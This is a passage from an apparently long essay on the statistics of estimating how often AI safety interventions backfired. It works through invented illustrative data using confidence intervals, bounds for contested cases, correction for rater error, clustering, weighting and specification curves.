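- putting people off with strange or extreme views
- supporting the leading AI companies, which led to a race
- too little independent thought
- campaigning for an unhelpful pause in AI development
- neglecting policy in the past

Only some of these would be backfires. Supporting the companies is the clearest case, and extreme views or the pause campaign might qualify if they turned people against the cause. Neglecting policy was an omission, so it can't be counted as an intervention. Interviewees were also asked only for mistakes and didn't go through a list of interventions saying which had helped, so the interviews supply candidates for B but nothing for N.

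The interviewer cautioned that if three people mentioned a problem, the other 14 didn't necessarily disagree, because not every subject came up in every interview. The sample favoured diversity and seniority, but also people who were easy to reach, and everybody in it took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. No one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, although many participants criticised it. Opinions may well have changed, as the last interview was more than two and a half years ago.

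Online forums sometimes hold votes on whether a particular organisation has done good. Readers can usually mark that they agree or disagree with a statement, and on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum the votes of established users can carry more weight. These votes are weak evidence about sign. Only people interested enough to open the thread vote, they can see the running total first, and somebody with an opinion wrote the statement. An organisation's staff and friends may also vote in its favour. A net score of +12 might be 12 votes to none or 40 to 28.

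No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a defined group of experts whether each of a list of named AI safety interventions was net positive or negative. The Coefficient Giving survey was about careers, and Schmied's estimate that AI safety has probably been good on balance is one person's view. Anyone who cites expert opinion on how often interventions backfired is therefore citing the views of individuals.

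### Predictions to score later

A survey could also ask about interventions that are just beginning. The organisers would list, say, 100 projects announced in 2026 and ask respondents for the probability that a panel using the published codebook will code each one "negative" in 2031. Hindsight can't affect the answers because nobody knows the outcomes yet. Cases that the panel later codes "contested" or "too early" would be left out of the scoring, and the organisers should announce that rule at the start.

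The usual way to score probability estimates is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose five of the 100 projects turn out negative. A respondent who said 5 per cent for every project scores 0.048. Another gave 40 per cent to ten projects, four of which turned out negative, and 1 per cent to the other 90, one of which did. That respondent scores 0.034. The difference is small because backfires are rare, but the second respondent's answers help show which projects to avoid, while the first's give only the average rate.

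The respondents would be forecasting a panel's verdict, which may be wrong, and a clever respondent might base a forecast on the panel's prejudices. Respondents might also know the people running the projects. Even so, the dates and answers together would record how confident informed people were at the time they answered.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested having ordinary people mark which predictions in Kurzweil's book they agreed with, then comparing their results with Kurzweil's ten years later. Another commenter replied that they had done this in the margins of their copy as a high-school student when the book came out, and thought they had left it at home when they went to college.

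## Turning the codes into a rate

When both panels have finished, every case has a sign verdict and a record of how strongly people recommended it. The table below shows an invented dataset of 60 sampled interventions, all recommended by someone and old enough to judge, so none is coded "too early". Each row is a subset of the row above, though this may not hold in real data.

| Class (invented data) | Cases | Good | No effect | Contested | Backfired | Backfire rate | 95% interval |
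|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled | 60 | 30 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 10% | 4–21% |
| Positive in expectation | 40 | 21 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 12.5% | 4–27% |
| Highly confident | 12 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 33% | 10–65% |
| Highly confident, no recorded dissent | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 1–72% |

### What the intervals allow

The last column gives exact 95 per cent (Clopper-Pearson) intervals. In the top row, the interval runs from just under 4 per cent to just over 20 per cent, and true rates in that range fit the data reasonably well. At the lower limit, six or more backfires in 60 cases would occur only one time in 40, and at the upper limit six or fewer would be equally rare. According to a software manual hosted by Quantargo, this method is too conservative and two others give shorter exact intervals, but with 12 cases any valid interval is wide.

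The top row shows that backfires were neither very rare nor the usual result. The bottom row supports almost no conclusion because it has only five cases. Even if none of them had backfired, the interval would run from zero to 52 per cent.

A critic would quote the 33 per cent. The fair comparison is with the other 48 cases, of which two backfired (4 per cent), because the 10 per cent for the whole sample includes the 12 confident cases. If confidence had nothing to do with backfiring, four or more of the six backfires would be among the 12 confident cases only about 1.2 per cent of the time. So in this invented field, confident recommendations probably did go wrong more often than the rest. But the evidence is fragile. If the panel changed its verdict on one of the four confident cases that backfired to "no effect", the 1.2 per cent would become 5 per cent.

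The intervals also treat the 60 cases as a random sample from a very large field. If the sampling frames contain only 150 interventions, the interval for the field's past rate should be about three-quarters as wide. The narrower interval doesn't help a donor who wants to predict the next case, because even a complete history is only a sample of what this way of making recommendations tends to produce.

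### Bounds for contested cases

The rates in the table count the nine contested cases as if none had backfired, which favors the field. Leaving them out of both B and N would assume that contested cases backfired as often as settled ones. Projects that people argue about for years may well have backfired more often.

The safer approach is to calculate the rate twice, once counting none of the contested cases as backfires and once counting all of them. For the whole sample this gives 6 in 60 and 15 in 60, or 10 to 25 per cent. For the confident class it gives 33 to 58 per cent. Only better evidence about the contested cases would narrow these ranges, because a larger sample would contain more of them too.

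A range that also allows for chance runs from the bottom of the lower rate's interval to the top of the higher rate's. That is about 4 to 38 per cent for the whole sample and 10 to 85 per cent for the confident class.

The sign panel's probabilities allow a guess between the bounds. If its members gave the nine contested cases an average 40 per cent chance of having done harm, those cases add 3.6 expected backfires, and the rate is 9.6 in 60, or 16 per cent. The guess is only as good as the panel's judgment, so it can supplement the bounds but not replace them.

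### Correcting for raters' mistakes

Raters will miss some backfires and report others that never happened. Epidemiologists have the same trouble with imperfect blood tests, and they correct for it with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of real backfires that raters catch, and specificity is the share of other cases that they correctly clear. The observed rate is a mixture of real backfires and false alarms:

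observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If raters catch 80 per cent of real backfires and clear 95 per cent of the rest, an observed rate of 10 per cent becomes

(0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75 ≈ 6.7%

Four of the 60 interventions really backfired. Raters would on average catch 3.2 of them and wrongly flag 2.8 of the other 56. That adds up to the six they reported, nearly half of which would be false alarms.

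The correction can lower the rate, raise it or leave it unchanged. With these error rates, 12.5 per cent falls to 10, 20 per cent stays the same, and 33 per cent rises to 38. False alarms come from the cases that didn't backfire, so they matter most when backfires are rare. If the true rate is 10 per cent and sensitivity is 80 per cent, false alarms and missed backfires cancel out when specificity is about 97.8 per cent, according to software documentation from the Bristol Vaccine Centre.

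The hard part is finding out how accurate the raters are. Edwards and colleagues work through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 per cent) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and was negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for the test's errors gave a rate of 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of the change came from the single false positive among the 32 uninfected people. Without it, the corrected rate would have been about 5.7 per cent.

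HIV test results can be checked against a better test, but there is no equivalent for codes of AI safety interventions. Kappa doesn't solve this, because two raters can make the same mistake. A check on 50 cases, 20 of them suspected backfires, would measure only how well the raters agree with whoever chose the 20. Suppose such a check gave the 80 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity used above. If those figures were exact, the standard error of the 6.7 per cent rate would be 5.2 points. Allowing for the small size of the check raises it to 7.2 points, which gives an interval from zero to about 21 per cent.

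Without such a check, Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible error rates. The formula rules out some of them. For example, a specificity of 85 per cent gives a corrected rate of about −8 per cent, and according to Ausvet's online calculator, a negative rate means the assumed error rates don't fit the data. Raters who wrongly flagged 15 per cent of harmless cases would have reported about nine backfires in 60 even if no intervention had backfired.

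Error rates may also differ between classes. Confident projects tend to be famous, so raters may be more likely both to spot real harm in them and to imagine harm that didn't happen. If sensitivity were 95 per cent and specificity 85 per cent for that class alone, correcting for rater error would lower its rate from 33 per cent to 23 instead of raising it to 38.

### Related cases count for less

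The intervals assume that the cases are independent, and in AI safety they rarely are. The same few funders paid for many of them, and the same people moved from one to the next. When cases come in families, a standard adjustment divides the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the size of each family and r measures how closely the outcomes within a family go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the 60 cases form 12 families of five, and r is 0.5, the divisor is 3. The sample then carries about as much information as 20 independent cases. Two backfires in 20 is still 10 per cent, but the interval widens from 4–21 per cent to 1–32 per cent.

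The effect can be larger in a small class. Suppose three of the four confident backfires are a company, the fund that backed it and the fellowship that supplied its staff, and most of the harm came through the company. The rule for nested cases counts all three separately because different people recommended each one. But a reader who merges them gets 2 in 10, or 20 per cent, with an interval of 3 to 56 per cent.

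Verdicts can also be related because they rest on the same disputed belief. If three of the six backfires are in B only because they sped up AI, a panel that decided faster AI was harmless would remove all three, and the rate would drop from 10 per cent to 5. No formula based on families of projects would show this, so the sign panel should note which general beliefs each verdict depends on. A reader who rejects one of those beliefs can then recalculate the rate without it.

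### Weighting by money or effect

So far a $20,000 retreat has counted as much as a $30 million grant. Suppose the 54 interventions that didn't backfire cost a total of $340 million, five of the backfires cost a total of $10 million, and the sixth cost $150 million. Backfires account for $160 million of the $500 million spent, or 32 per cent. Without the $150 million case, the figure is 3 per cent. If every case counts equally, removing that one lowers the rate only from 10 per cent to 8.5.

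Weighting interventions equally suits a donor who wants to know how often proposals go wrong, while weighting them by money spent suits someone asking what became of the field's budget. But spending is a poor measure of effect. A book costs far less than a laboratory, so it would get little weight, even though awareness-raising is one of the most disputed cases.

Weighting by effect comes closest to what most people care about, and it can reverse the impression the rate gives. Give each of the 30 good interventions a benefit of 1 unit, and five of the backfires a harm of 1 unit each. If the sixth did 40 units of harm, the total is

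30 − 5 − 40 = −15

Only one intervention in ten backfired, but the field did net harm. If the sixth case had done 20 units of harm, the total would be +5. The backfire rate is the same either way, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether AI safety has been good on balance.

This calculation needs the size of each effect as well as its sign, and sizes are much harder to get. Even for RLHF, Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of how much ChatGPT had sped up AI didn't overlap. The sample may also miss rare disasters. If one intervention in 200 does enormous harm, a random sample of 60 has a 74 per cent chance of including no such case.

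### Every defensible denominator

Each of these choices changes the rate, and people who know which answer they want can usually find a choice that produces it. One remedy is to calculate the rate under every defensible combination and publish them all, an exercise that some social scientists call a specification curve. The analyst plots the rates from lowest to highest and marks underneath which choices produced each one. A small part of it, for the invented data, looks like this:

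| Class | No contested case backfired | Contested cases left out | All contested cases backfired | None backfired, corrected for rater error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled (60) | 10% | 12% | 25% | 7% |
| Positive in expectation (40) | 12.5% | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| Highly confident (12) | 33% | 44% | 58% | 38% |
| Highly confident, no recorded dissent (5) | 20% | 25% | 40% | 20% |

The last column uses the 80 and 95 per cent error rates throughout. The 16 rates range from 7 to 58 per cent. Adding three baselines, a version with related cases merged and a version weighted by money would produce 192 rates.

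The analyst needs to define "defensible", or the curve could include any rate. They should list the permitted choices before seeing any outcome and drop those that answer a different question. For example, counting "no effect" as a backfire would give 21 in 60, or 35 per cent, which resembles a medical reversal rate and belongs in a separate table.

Averaging the rates would also be a mistake, since four of the 16 rest on the same five cases. The curve is more useful for showing which choice matters. Here, moving from the whole sample to the confident class adds 23 percentage points, while correcting for rater error changes no rate by more than five. People who disagree about the backfire rate in this field should therefore focus on what counts as a confident recommendation. Any fault in the sampling frames also affects every rate, so even a curve with 192 points can be wrong throughout.

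### Which rate applies to the next project

Suppose a donor in 2026 is considering a fellowship with highly confident backers and no objectors. It belongs to all four classes in the table, so its chance of backfiring could be 10, 12.5, 33 or 20 per cent.

The life insurer had the same problem with Alice, and Roth and Tolbert discuss a starker case. At a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only ten paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout present. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 per cent if we treat him as a spectator, 10 per cent as a scout and 33 per cent as a Canadian. A common answer, which they trace to Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with reliable data. For the fellowship, the narrowest class has only five cases, too few to be reliable, so the donor has to use a broader one, without guidance on which.

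Their own solution, for people who make many predictions, works like this:

1. Take two models that each give every case a probability. Say one predicts backfires from the type of project and the other from how confident its backers were.
2. Find the cases on which they differ by more than some tolerance, and divide these into those where the first model gives the higher number and those where the second does.
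3. Take the larger group and look at how often its members really backfired. The models' average predictions for the group differ by more than the tolerance, so at least one of them must miss the observed rate by more than half of it.
4. Correct that model, which lowers its average squared error, and repeat. The error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end, and it ends with two models that rarely disagree by much.

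In step three, the group has to be large enough for its observed rate to be informative. Suppose the models disagree about 12 interventions, with one giving each a 10 per cent chance of backfiring and the other 40 per cent. If three of the 12 backfired, that would not be strong evidence against either model. At 10 per cent, three or more would backfire 11 per cent of the time, and at 40 per cent, three or fewer would backfire 23 per cent of the time.

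Roth and Tolbert estimate that the whole procedure needs about 34,000 data points for the two models to agree within 5 percentage points on 95 per cent of cases, with 95 per cent confidence. This assumes the models start with a squared error of at most 0.1, which is easy to meet here because predicting 10 per cent for everything already achieves 0.09. A funder that made 300 grants a year would need 113 years to collect that much data, even if it learned how every grant turned out. With 60 cases, the same formula, which is rough because it ignores constants, gives agreement only within about 31 points on 69 per cent of cases. That margin is wider than the gap between the two rates the donor is trying to choose between, 10 and 33 per cent.

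Roth and Tolbert stress that the procedure wouldn't settle an individual case even with unlimited data. It also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, but a fellowship starting in 2026 may have little in common with an organisation founded in 2015.

### Whether advocates have learned

People may have learned from their mistakes, which is one reason to doubt that past and future cases are alike. This idea gets some support from Ben West's view, in *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip*, that early advocates had misjudged a risk they already knew about.

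Comparing older interventions with newer ones can test for learning. Suppose five of the six backfires are among the 30 oldest cases and one is among the 30 newest. The rate seems to have fallen from 17 to 3 per cent, but a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about one time in five. Newer projects have also had less time to do visible damage, so the comparison is fair only if coders judge every project at the same age and ignore what later became known about the older ones.

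Advocates might also learn to write more carefully without choosing safer projects. The confident class would then shrink, and a donor who looked only at confidence would think the danger had passed. If this count ever influenced grants, applicants would have a reason to hedge on purpose. Comparing the backfire rate for all recommended interventions across the years would reveal this, because hedged projects stay in that class.

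### The rate a pessimist needs

The pessimistic induction can support several conclusions, and they need different rates. The mildest is that advocates were overconfident. If "highly confident" meant at least 90 per cent sure of doing no harm, a backfire rate clearly above 10 per cent would show overconfidence. In the invented data, the probability of four or more backfires in 12 would be only 2.6 per cent if the true rate were 10 per cent, which supports the pessimist. But if the three related backfires are counted as one, the corresponding probability rises to 26 per cent, and the data no longer support that conclusion.

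A stronger conclusion is that a confident recommendation gives no reason to expect more good than harm. For this, backfires must be roughly as common as successes, if the typical harm is as large as the typical benefit. Where a third of interventions make no difference, the pessimist needs a backfire rate of about one in three. The confident class meets this standard, with four successes and four backfires. The sample as a whole doesn't, since it has 30 successes and six backfires. It would meet it if the typical harm were five times the typical benefit:

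6 × 5 = 30 × 1

A 10 per cent backfire rate therefore supports neither pessimism nor optimism without evidence about how large the harms are.

No frequency can establish DiGiovanni's conclusion by itself, because that conclusion depends on whether our comparisons of actions are arbitrary. He grants that disagreement about this depends partly on how people extrapolate from past backfires, and that these intuitions are hard to spell out. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an essay that accepts some of his argument, objects that it is unclear where trusting a best guess should give way to suspending judgment. A backfire rate can't settle that either, but it could make one side's extrapolation less plausible. If only 2 per cent of confident recommendations backfired, that should trouble someone who thinks the record shows consistently fragile judgment, and if half did, it should trouble someone who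 trusts best guesses.

Telling those two scenarios apart takes few cases, but estimating a rate near one in three takes many more. An interval of about ten points either side of 33 per cent needs about 85 independent confident recommendations. If one in five sampled interventions qualifies, as in the invented data, the team would have to code about 430. AI safety may not yet have had that many interventions old enough to judge.
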